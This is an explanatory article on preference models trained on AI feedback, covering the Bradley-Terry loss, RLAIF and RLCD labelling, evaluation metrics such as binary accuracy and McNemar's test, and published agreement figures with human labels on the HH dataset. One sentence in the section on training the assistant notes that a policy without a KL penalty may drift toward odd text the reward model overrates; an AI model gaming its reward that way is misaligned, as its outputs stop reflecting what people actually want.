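# Measuring how well preference models trained on AI feedback agree with human labels

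## What is a preference model, and how can one be trained on AI feedback?

A preference model is a language model that scores responses instead of writing them. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or a language model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt, and then use its scores to train an AI assistant. When people make the comparisons, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and since 2022 several groups have used a language model to make them instead. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that this costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

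A preference model trained on AI feedback learns to predict the AI's choices, which may differ from a person's. Researchers can check this by running the model on pairs of responses that people have already labelled and counting how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred.

### A pair and its two scores

Preference models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two candidate responses, one of which is labeled "preferred". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response contains only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The human annotator preferred the second response.

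For other pairs, the label depends more on what the labeller has to decide. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first response recommends an app, and a revised response declines because hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A labeller choosing the less harmful response would pick the revision, but one choosing the more helpful response, and taking the request at face value, could well pick the first.

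A preference model scores each of the two responses separately, taking the prompt and one response as input and returning a number. According to Liu and colleagues, engineers usually build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model, which predicts the next word, with a small component that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single score. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper whose set-up the company's later work reuses, places the scoring component on the last token (the last word or word fragment) of the text.

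To get from two scores to a prediction, subtract one from the other. If d is the score of the first response minus the score of the second, the model's probability that the first is the preferred one is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function, and statisticians call the resulting model of pairwise choice the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.52, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. Swapping the responses flips the sign of d, so 0.73 becomes 0.27.

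The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 5 and 4 lead to the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3, and adding a constant to every score changes none of the predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data can determine only these differences. A score of 5 therefore means little on its own. A 5 on one prompt also doesn't necessarily indicate a better response than a 4 on another, because the training comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt.

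### The training loss

Training adjusts the model until the labels in the dataset become probable under this formula. Suppose first that the labels are hard, meaning that each one simply records which response won. With d now standing for the preferred response's score minus the other's, the loss on a pair is

log(1 + e^(−d))

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* uses a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the preferred response. Training averages this loss over a batch of response pairs and changes the model's parameters to lower the average.

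A label can also be soft, for example a probability of 0.6 that the first response is better. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) has the general form of the loss, although for a somewhat different kind of score. Writing p for the label and P for the model's probability, it is

−[p log P + (1 − p) log(1 − P)]

When p = 1, the second term is zero, leaving the hard-label loss. The two kinds of label affect the scores differently, as a few worked values show.

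| Score difference d | Probability P | Loss, hard label (p = 1) | Loss, soft label (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when P is also 0.6, at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and rises if the gap widens further. The choice of label therefore affects how confident the trained preference model will be, regardless of which response it ranks first.

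### Where the labels come from

Much of the work on helpfulness and harmlessness takes its human labels from Anthropic's HH dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Each entry contains a conversation, two candidates for the assistant's next response, and a crowdworker's choice between them. The core of the dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds of collection added 74,000 more for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. All of these are hard labels. A label is called a gold label when researchers treat it as the correct answer in a test.

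*Constitutional AI* uses no human labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues first fine-tune an assistant on revised, less harmful versions of a model's own answers. This assistant then writes two responses to each of 182,831 prompts that invite harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of those prompts and a language model generated the rest.

A separate language model, the feedback model, then gets a few worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question of the same kind. The question contains the conversation, a written principle picked at random from a list of 16, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One of the principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

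Bai and colleagues compute the label from the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, so the model does not have to write anything. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to one. If the raw probabilities were 0.30 and 0.20, with the rest spread over other continuations, the label would be 0.6 for response A. The loss uses this soft label as p.

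In a variant of the procedure, the feedback model first writes out its reasoning step by step. It has usually stated which response is better by the end of that reasoning, so the probabilities used as labels end up close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found that the trained assistant behaved better if they clamped these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the arithmetic above, a clamped label corresponds to a score difference of at most 0.41.

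"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its preference model was trained on both AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, so roughly four in ten labels came from people. Lee and colleagues later trained preference models on AI labels alone for each of their tasks.

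However, two responses to the same prompt from the same model tend to be about equally good, which makes it hard for the feedback model to choose between them. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a conversation in which a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. One response suggests doing it in a tweet, and the other suggests wording the claim more generally. Neither discourages the user, and it is unclear which a person should prefer. LLaMA-7B, acting as the feedback model, gave them preference probabilities of 0.422 and 0.577. The researchers found that about 60% of its labels were even closer to 50/50.

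RLCD, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, skips the judging step. The same language model writes both responses from two opposed versions of the prompt. Yang and colleagues insert a description in parentheses where the assistant's reply begins, for instance "(harmless, helpful response)" in one version and "(harmful, unhelpful response)" in the other. They wrote sixteen pairs of descriptions for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. The response from the favourable prompt automatically receives the hard label "preferred". For the conversation about the insult, this method produced one response that warned of serious consequences and another that urged the user to go ahead.

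"AI feedback" is a slightly loose term for this method, because no feedback model takes part. The preference labels are based on the assumption that the language model followed its prompts, which it sometimes fails to do. Yang and colleagues accept the resulting noise to get pairs that differ more clearly. They also keep the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible, because otherwise the responses might differ in ways unrelated to harm, and the preference model could learn those differences instead.

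They also kept the RLCD pairs and replaced only the labels, using the scoring method from *Constitutional AI*. When LLaMA-7B did the generating and labelling, GPT-4 as judge preferred the assistant trained on the original RLCD labels in 86% of comparisons for harmlessness. With LLaMA-30B, the figure was about 55%. These results call for some caution because the judge was itself a language model, but the gap at the smaller size is very large. LLaMA-7B was apparently much better at writing a harmful response on request than at identifying one afterwards.

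### From scores to a trained assistant

The rest of the pipeline is the same however the labels were produced. The assistant being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The preference model, usually called the reward model at this stage, scores that response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. The preference model's ability to score a single response is useful here because there is no second response to compare it with.

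Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. As Liu and colleagues set it out, the policy maximises

average score − τ × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's responses have drifted in distribution from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, the policy may find its way to odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

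### Agreement of the labels and agreement of the model

In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers a response with an AI proxy, so the question is how well that proxy matches human preferences. Two models serve as proxies. The feedback model labels the training pairs, and the preference model, fitted to those labels, predicts which response is preferred in new pairs. Researchers can compare either model with human labels, and the results may differ.

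Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models on a summarisation task to measure how often AI labels, and preference models trained on them, matched human preferences. With a plain prompt, the large version's labels matched 76.1% of the time, and the preference model trained on them matched 77.9% of the time. With a more detailed prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the labels matched 78.0% of the time, but the preference model matched only 74.2% of the time. For the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS, the figures were 62.7% for the labels and 66.4% for the preference model.

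Lee and colleagues checked the labels on pairs where the human annotators had been highly confident, but checked the preference models on a separate held-out set, so subtracting one kind of figure from the other would be a mistake. Comparing the two prompts is safer because each comparison stays within one measure. The prompt that produced better labels also produced the worse preference model, but this is a single reversal between two training runs, and some of it may be chance.

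A preference model's rankings could in principle be far more accurate than the AI labels it was trained on. Suppose the feedback model picks the wrong response in 30% of pairs, at random. Over a large dataset, the better response is still chosen 70% of the time, which is enough for the preference model to learn to score better responses higher. Systematic errors don't average out this way. If the feedback model tends to pick the longer response whenever the choice is close, the preference model can learn to favor length too.

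A feedback model's choice can depend on the order in which it sees the two responses. When Lee and colleagues swapped the responses and asked again, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large version. They averaged the two answers to reduce the effect. A preference model that receives one response at a time has no information about position, so it could not reproduce this bias. But it can still be worse than its labels, because a smaller model may fail to capture distinctions that a larger one makes. All the preference models in the study started from PaLM 2 XS, which is much smaller than the feedback model that supplied most of the labels.

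Nobody can check RLCD's labels against the HH dataset, because they exist only for the pairs that RLCD generated. The pairs in the HH test set were not generated from favourable and unfavourable prompts, so RLCD cannot label them. When Yang and colleagues compare RLCD with human labels, they are therefore testing the preference model. Bai and colleagues tested labelling ability directly by running candidate feedback models on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written.

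These two kinds of result are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues cite *Constitutional AI* in their main text for the conditions under which an RLAIF preference model agrees with people more often than chance, but in their appendix they describe the same finding as being about how well a language model labels the data.

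## How are binary accuracy and assigned probability computed?

Both measures come from a single run of the preference model over pairs that people have labelled:

1. Set aside human-labelled pairs that played no part in training.
2. Give the preference model the prompt with each response in turn, and record the two scores.
3. Subtract the other response's score from the gold response's score. Call the difference d.
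4. Mark the pair correct if d is above zero, and convert d to a probability with the logistic function.
5. Average the marks over all pairs to get binary accuracy, and average the probabilities to get assigned probability.

With N test pairs, and d_i for the difference on pair i, the formulas are

binary accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[d_i > 0]

assigned probability = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 + e^(−d_i))

where 1[d_i > 0] equals 1 if d_i is positive and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues computed both for their RLCD and RLAIF preference models, using 2,000 gold pairs from the HH dataset.

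The first step takes some care when the model has trained on human labels from the same source. Conversations in the HH dataset continue from whichever response the crowdworker picked, so the prompt of a later comparison includes the response picked in an earlier one. Splitting the data by pair can therefore put text from the test pairs into the training set, which splitting by conversation avoids. A preference model trained only on AI feedback has no human labels in its training data, though that data may include the test prompts. Yang and colleagues, for example, used the same prompts for training and testing.

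### Ties

People sometimes can't choose between two responses, and researchers usually drop those pairs, so accuracy is computed only on pairs where somebody saw a difference. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers rate the strength of each preference and kept only comparisons rated above the weakest option. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) excluded pairs that users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing anonymous models, had voted a tie.

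The preference model can also produce a tie by giving both responses the same score. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward model quality, defines accuracy with a strict "greater than" sign, as in the formula above, so a tied pair counts as wrong. The alternative is to give a tie half a point. The choice rarely matters for scores stored at full precision, but many AI systems use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which a score between 4 and 8 has to be a multiple of 1/32, so a model with small score differences could produce a fair number of ties. Assigned probability needs no special rule, because a tie contributes 0.5.

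### Why chance is 50% and 0.5

A preference model that scored responses at random would rank the gold response higher in half the pairs, so *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, gives 50% as its chance level. On most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Chance on those prompts is 25%, so a score of 60% is a much better result there than on *RewardBench*.

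A model whose scores are unrelated to the human labels has an average assigned probability of 0.5. For such a model, a score difference of +2 is as likely as a difference of −2, and the corresponding probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, average 0.5. The same is true for a difference of any size, so the average is 0.5 whether the model's probabilities are mostly near 0.5 or mostly near 0 and 1. A model that gave every response the same score would also average 0.5, although its binary accuracy would be 0% under the strict rule for ties.

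### Cohen's kappa

Studies of human raters often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. The formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get P_e, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each category and adds up the products.

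In a preference test the human and the model are the two raters, and binary accuracy is P_o. Suppose the researcher shuffles each pair so that the gold response comes first half the time, and the model picks the first response in a share q of pairs. Then

P_e = 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is, and kappa reduces to 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 65% becomes a kappa of 0.30, and 75% becomes 0.50. Anything under 50% comes out negative. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a medical imaging paper, cites a common convention that 0.6 or more is "substantial agreement", which here would take an accuracy of 80%.

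With balanced classes, kappa is accuracy on a different scale. It adds no information, but it helps in comparing a preference test with studies that report only kappa. The shuffling is essential because preference datasets often store the gold response first in every pair. Kappa computed on data in that order is zero regardless of the accuracy, because P_e then equals P_o.

### When the two measures disagree

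Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while assigned probability also depends on the size of the difference. The two can therefore rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Here are the probabilities that two imaginary models give to the gold response in five pairs:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
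| 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| **Binary accuracy** | 80% | 60% |
| **Assigned probability** | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Model A is right on four of the five pairs, but its average assigned probability is below the chance level of 0.5. Its probability is only 0.05 above 0.5 on each correct pair, a total of 0.20, and 0.40 below on the one confident mistake. Model B makes more mistakes, but each is by a small margin. The choice between the two models depends partly on calibration, which neither average measures.

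### Sampling error

Five pairs are far too few to judge a real model, and even a test with thousands leaves some uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper on the statistics of model testing, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger population. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for an accuracy p on N independent pairs it is

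√(p(1 − p)/N)

When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 pairs and 1.6 points with 1,000. Halving it requires four times as many pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so with 2,000 pairs, a score of 52% is compatible with chance but 53% is not. Yang and colleagues' description could mean 2,000 pairs for each type of prompt or 2,000 in total. If there were only 1,000 per type, a score of 53% would also be compatible with chance.

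The uncertainty is much larger for small subsets. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes a category with only 47 pairs, where an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points. The paper uses the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that stays reliable when the sample is small or the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

The standard error of assigned probability is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities divided by √N. This differs from the formula for binary accuracy because the probabilities are fractions, not zeros and ones. Miller points out that Llama 3's developers used the zero-or-one formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide. The difference can be large for models trained on soft labels. If every probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.1, and with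 2,000 pairs the standard error is at most about 0.002. An assigned probability of 0.51 would then be statistically well above chance, even though the model barely favours the gold response.

The meaning of the error bar depends on whether the claim is about a fixed set of pairs or the wider population of similar pairs. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the US standards agency's February 2026 statistical guide, makes this distinction for test questions. A preference model gives the same text the same score each time, so its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs has no sampling error. The formulas above are for claims about the wider population, which researchers nearly always want to make. They account only for random variation in which pairs are sampled. The interval doesn't widen to account for wrong labels or an unrepresentative choice of pairs, however much these distort the score.

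### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose Model C gets 66% of 2,000 pairs right and Model D gets 64%. If each had been tested on its own sample, the standard error of the 2-point gap would be about 1.5 points, and the gap could easily be chance. But researchers normally run both models on the same pairs. Some pairs are easy for both and some are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. To take advantage of this, one needs to know where the two models differ:

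| | Model D right | Model D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model C right** | 1,200 | 120 |
| **Model C wrong** | 80 | 600 |

The models get the same result on 1,800 pairs, and as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes, such pairs carry no information about a difference between them. That leaves 200. If the two were equally good, each should win about half of those, and Model C won 120. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, turns this into a number. Writing b and c for the two counts of disagreement,

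z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

which here is 40/√200, or 2.83. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tests if the models were really equal.

With a different overlap, the same two accuracies can give a weaker result. If both models are right on 900 pairs and both wrong on 300, with Model C alone right on 420 and Model D alone right on 380, the gap is still 2 points, but z falls to 1.41. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Readers therefore can't tell from the two accuracies alone whether one model is better. Publishing the result for each pair would let them run the test themselves.

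Accuracy percentages alone can sometimes show that a difference is unlikely to be significant. Yang and colleagues' two larger preference models scored 66.2% and 66.7% on helpfulness, a gap of 10 pairs in 2,000. That gap would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if the models disagreed on no more than 26 pairs. Models trained on different data almost certainly disagree far more often, so the result is best read as a tie.

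Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 matched pairs. They advise against two popular versions, the exact test and the one with a "continuity correction", because both are too cautious. When there was no real difference, the exact test gave a false positive only 2% of the time on average, when 5% was allowed, and it therefore misses more real differences. Of the 2026 studies, the legal reward model paper still uses the exact test and the Ukrainian grammar paper still uses the correction. With 200 disagreements this hardly matters (the correction moves the p-value from 0.005 to 0.006), but it could change the result on a small subset.

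For assigned probability, the equivalent is to subtract one model's probability from the other's on every pair and compute the standard error of those differences. Miller recommends such paired analysis where practicable. His sample-size formula implies that a researcher needs roughly 2,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gap in accuracy if the models disagree on 10% of the pairs, and about 7,800 if they disagree on 40%.

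### Pairs from the same conversation

All of these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. In the HH dataset, a conversation typically contains about four comparisons, which share a topic, a crowdworker and much of their text. If the crowdworker has unusual tastes, the preference model may well get all four wrong. Four pairs from one conversation therefore provide less information than four from separate conversations.

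Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly results within a group move together. If every conversation supplies m pairs, and the correlation between their results is r, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

With four pairs per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for 2,000 pairs rises from 1.1 points to 1.4. With a correlation of 1, it rises to 2.2, as if there were only 500 pairs. Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concern the same passage, but added 10% on another.

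The size of the problem in a preference test depends on how the researcher drew the pairs. A random sample of 2,000 pairs from tens of thousands will contain few from the same conversation, while a sample of 500 complete conversations will consist entirely of pairs grouped by conversation. McNemar's test also understates the uncertainty in the grouped sample. One solution is to resample whole conversations with replacement many times and measure how much the gap between the models varies. The free software in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this kind of resampling for a single model's score.

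### Comparing many models

Studies of AI feedback often test several preference models at once, and each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Comparing every pair among four models takes six comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, and at least one of the six comparisons was significant at the 5% level in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%.

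Such corrections can change a published ranking. Chandrahas reanalysed the accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies and so could not pair the results question by question. A paired test might have found some of the three gaps significant. Most preference tests are several times smaller than MMLU, so a gap of about a point between models is even weaker evidence of a real difference there.

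## How closely have preference models trained on AI feedback matched human labels?

Preference models trained on AI feedback have matched human labels on 35.6% to 81% of pairs from the HH dataset. The lowest figure, for harmlessness, comes from a 2023 experiment with a 7-billion-parameter feedback model. The highest, for helpfulness, comes from a 2025 experiment with a feedback model ten times as large. Better labels probably account for much of the improvement, but the experiments also differ in their training responses, their preference models and possibly their test pairs.

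### The first tests of AI labels

Before using AI feedback for training, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two responses. Of their 438 comparisons, 221 came from earlier Anthropic work. Models could already get well over 90% of those right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtler kinds of harmlessness. In some, the better response was harmless and helpful rather than evasive.

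Bai and colleagues had language models answer the comparisons as multiple-choice questions and, for reference, ran preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The language models improved with size, and the researchers expected those with more than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with these preference models. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger language models considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more.

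In a second test, the language model read 254 conversations one at a time and judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each. Crowdworkers and independent reviewers had rated each conversation's harmfulness on a five-point scale, and the test included only those that both had rated at the extremes. Yang and colleagues note that this arguably makes the task easier than judging HH pairs. Even so, they interpret the results as showing that a feedback model needs both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to agree with people more often than chance.

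Neither test involved a preference model trained on AI labels.

### Feedback from small models

Yang and colleagues tested preference models trained on data from LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, neither of which had any instruction training. They used each model to produce data by both RLAIF and RLCD, starting from slightly over 40,000 HH conversations for each type of prompt. The preference model was always a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, so "30B" below refers only to the model that produced the pairs and, for RLAIF, the labels.

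| Source of training data | Harmlessness: accuracy | Harmlessness: assigned probability | Helpfulness: accuracy | Helpfulness: assigned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-7B | 35.6% | 0.492 | 60.6% | 0.508 |
| RLCD-7B | 52.4% | 0.516 | 64.4% | 0.601 |
| RLAIF-30B | 45.7% | 0.489 | 66.2% | 0.551 |
| RLCD-30B | 55.9% | 0.542 | 66.7% | 0.628 |

The 2,000 gold pairs could be the number for each type of prompt or the total. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers take 1,000 validation and 1,000 test examples for each type from Anthropic's test data, which fits both readings. The 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 2.2 points if there are 2,000 pairs for each type, and 3.1 points if 2,000 is the total.

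With either 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, both RLAIF models are below chance on harmlessness by more than sampling error can explain, RLCD-30B is above chance, and all four models are well above chance on helpfulness. Only RLCD-7B's 52.4% on harmlessness depends on the number of pairs, since it is just significantly above chance with 2,000 but not with 1,000.

RLCD's leads over RLAIF on harmlessness, 16.8 points at 7B and 10.2 at 30B, are far too large to be due to chance. Its 3.8-point lead on helpfulness at 7B is significant with 2,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it would be significant only if the two preference models disagreed on at most about 37% of them. At 30B, the two methods tie on helpfulness.

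RLAIF also gained more from the larger model. Its accuracy rose by 10.1 points on harmlessness and 5.6 on helpfulness, more than sampling error would explain on either reading. RLCD's gains of 3.5 and 2.3 points are less certain.

Yang and colleagues don't report the spread of the individual probabilities, so readers can't calculate exact standard errors for the averages. But the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.5, so the standard error is at most about 0.011 with 2,000 pairs and 0.016 with 1,000. Even with standard errors that large, RLCD's leads in assigned probability on helpfulness (0.093 and 0.077) and on harmlessness at 30B (0.053) would be statistically significant if the samples were independent, though its 0.024 lead on harmlessness at 7B might not be.

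The RLAIF feedback models in this table were prompted without worked examples. When Yang and colleagues added the harmlessness examples from *Constitutional AI*, RLAIF-7B's agreement with human labels rose to 40.6%, still below chance, with an assigned probability of 0.489. RLAIF-30B's agreement rose to 57.0% and its assigned probability to 0.540. Changing the prompt therefore raised agreement by 11 points at the larger size, enough to bring RLAIF level with RLCD-30B.

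### Were the labels at fault?

The generated pairs had no human labels, so Yang and colleagues trained another LLaMA-7B preference model on the human labels in the HH data and counted how often it agreed with the AI labels.

| Source of training data | Harmlessness: label agreement with the human-trained model | Harmlessness: preference-model agreement with people | Helpfulness: label agreement with the human-trained model | Helpfulness: preference-model agreement with people |
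|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-7B | 44% | 35.6% | 56% | 60.6% |
| RLCD-7B | 54% | 52.4% | 68% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF-30B | 46% | 45.7% | 66% | 66.2% |
| RLCD-30B | 60% | 55.9% | 74% | 66.7% |

Measured against the human-trained model, RLAIF's harmlessness labels were already wrong more often than right, so most of the preference models' errors probably came from the labels. This standard is imperfect, though, because the human-trained model makes mistakes and, as the researchers point out, the crowdworkers' instructions may not match the prompts used for RLAIF and RLCD.

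The comparison also favours RLCD, because its pairs are more distinct and so should be easier for the human-trained model to rank. For helpfulness at 30B, RLCD's labels were 8 points better than RLAIF's, yet the resulting preference models tied on the HH pairs. Apparently, the extra label accuracy on easier pairs did little to help the preference model rank harder ones.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why RLCD's labels should be more accurate. Suppose the quality of each response follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the feedback model perceives each quality with an independent error of the same size. The true and perceived differences between two responses then have a correlation of 1/√2, and the probability of a correct label is

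1/2 + arcsin(1/√2)/π = 0.75

For close pairs, whose qualities differ by at most 0.2, the researchers' simulation gives only 0.528.

Suppose RLCD's opposed prompts make the two responses differ in average quality by 3 units. The response from the favourable prompt is then better 98% of the time, so the automatic label is nearly always right. RLCD also does better on close pairs, at 0.574, because the favourable prompt still makes its response somewhat more likely to be better.

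Measured agreement between RLAIF's labels and human labels was 44% to 66%, much lower than the 75% in the model. Independent errors alone can lower agreement towards 50% but not below it, so the figures of 44% and 46% point to a systematic error in the harmlessness labels.

### Larger feedback models

Lee and colleagues used a much stronger, instruction-trained feedback model, PaLM 2 L. They relabelled the existing HH pairs instead of generating new ones, so they could compare the AI labels directly with people's choices, and the preference models trained on the same kind of responses that appeared in the test. For comparison, they also trained preference models on the original human labels.

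| Task | Label agreement, best prompt | Preference model trained on AI labels | Preference model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |
| Summarisation | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

The contrast with the LLaMA results is largest on harmlessness, where the preference model trained on AI labels scored 69.7%, compared with 45.7% for RLAIF-30B. The stronger feedback model and the familiar responses are both likely reasons, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

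For the two HH tasks, the preference models agreed with human labels about as often as the AI labels they were trained on, with differences of 1.3 and 2.4 points. These columns can be more safely compared here than for summarisation, because only the summarisation labels came from a sample restricted to confident human choices. Lee and colleagues measured label agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. They split the HH test data, about 2,000 pairs per task, into two-thirds for validation and one-third for testing. If they measured preference-model accuracy on either part, the differences are within sampling error.

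The preference model trained on human labels was clearly better for helpfulness, by 8.2 points, but its 2.4-point lead for harmlessness could be chance. As Lee and colleagues note, this model has an advantage because its training and test labels come from the same distribution. It can learn the crowdworkers' habits along with their judgments of quality. It still disagreed with them on about a quarter of the pairs, so 72% to 76% agreement is a fairer standard than 100% for a preference model of this size.

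The wording of the labelling prompt mattered much less for PaLM 2 L than it had for LLaMA-30B. PaLM 2 L's agreement with human labels ranged across prompts from 66.8% to 69.1% for helpfulness and from 69.2% to 72.1% for harmlessness. Adding two worked examples to the plain prompt raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% but lowered it on helpfulness from 67.8% to 66.8%.

The form of the question can matter a great deal, however. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared two ways of getting labels from several language models, using a subset of 1,000 test pairs. In one, the feedback model chose between the two responses. In the other, it scored each response separately, and the higher score decided the label. These are the results for Llama-3.1-405B:

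| Labelling method | Helpfulness: label agreement | Harmlessness: label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Scoring each response alone | 74.3% | 81.6% |

The 21-point difference on harmlessness is many times the sampling error. Part of it could come from how ties were handled, since two responses scored separately can get the same score, and leaving out tied pairs would tend to raise agreement. Safety training can also make a labeller refuse to compare harmful responses, and the earlier Llama-3 gave so many invalid judgments on the harmlessness pairs that the study has no result for it.

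*Direct Advantage Regression* averaged the choices between two responses over both orders, so a simple preference for the first or second position can't explain why the first method did worse.

### Better training pairs

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement between preference models and human labels. It compares four ways of producing the same number of training pairs, using LLaMA-3.3-70B wherever a method needs a feedback model. The first follows *Constitutional AI*, as reimplemented by Yang and colleagues, and the second is RLCD. The third, which the paper calls conventional RLAIF, follows Lee and colleagues in asking the feedback model to reason before it labels a pair and in labelling each pair in both orders.

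Their own method trains the preference model in four equal stages, from easy pairs to hard ones:

1. A deliberately good response and a deliberately bad one, as in RLCD.
2. An ordinary response and a deliberately bad one.
3. A deliberately good response and an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary responses, labelled by the feedback model.

Only the last stage needs AI judgments, which cuts the number of pairs to label by three-quarters. All the figures below measure how well preference models agree with human labels in the HH data.

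| Training method | Gemma-1-2B, harmlessness | Gemma-1-2B, helpfulness | LLaMA-3-8B, harmlessness | LLaMA-3-8B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 55% | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| RLCD | 61% | 67% | 65% | 77% |
| Conventional RLAIF | 59% | 69% | 71% | 76% |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | 68% | 72% | 77% | 81% |

The first and third rows make the most informative comparison, because Lin and colleagues say that these methods differ only in how they label the pairs. With LLaMA-3-8B as the preference model, the better labelling procedure added 14 points on each task. A gap of that size would be significant with only 100 test pairs. Evidently, a large feedback model is not enough to produce a good preference model if the labelling procedure is poor.

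In these results, RLCD again beat the Constitutional AI method, by 6 to 15 points, but had no consistent advantage over conventional RLAIF. With LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 6 points lower than conventional RLAIF on harmlessness and 1 point higher on helpfulness. RLCD's original advantage seems to have been partly due to weak labels in the methods it was compared with.

Lee and colleagues trained on the HH responses, but conventional RLAIF reached 71% on harmlessness with newly generated ones, so training on the HH responses is not necessary for a score of around 70%. Label quality is therefore a more plausible explanation for the poor LLaMA results than unfamiliar responses.

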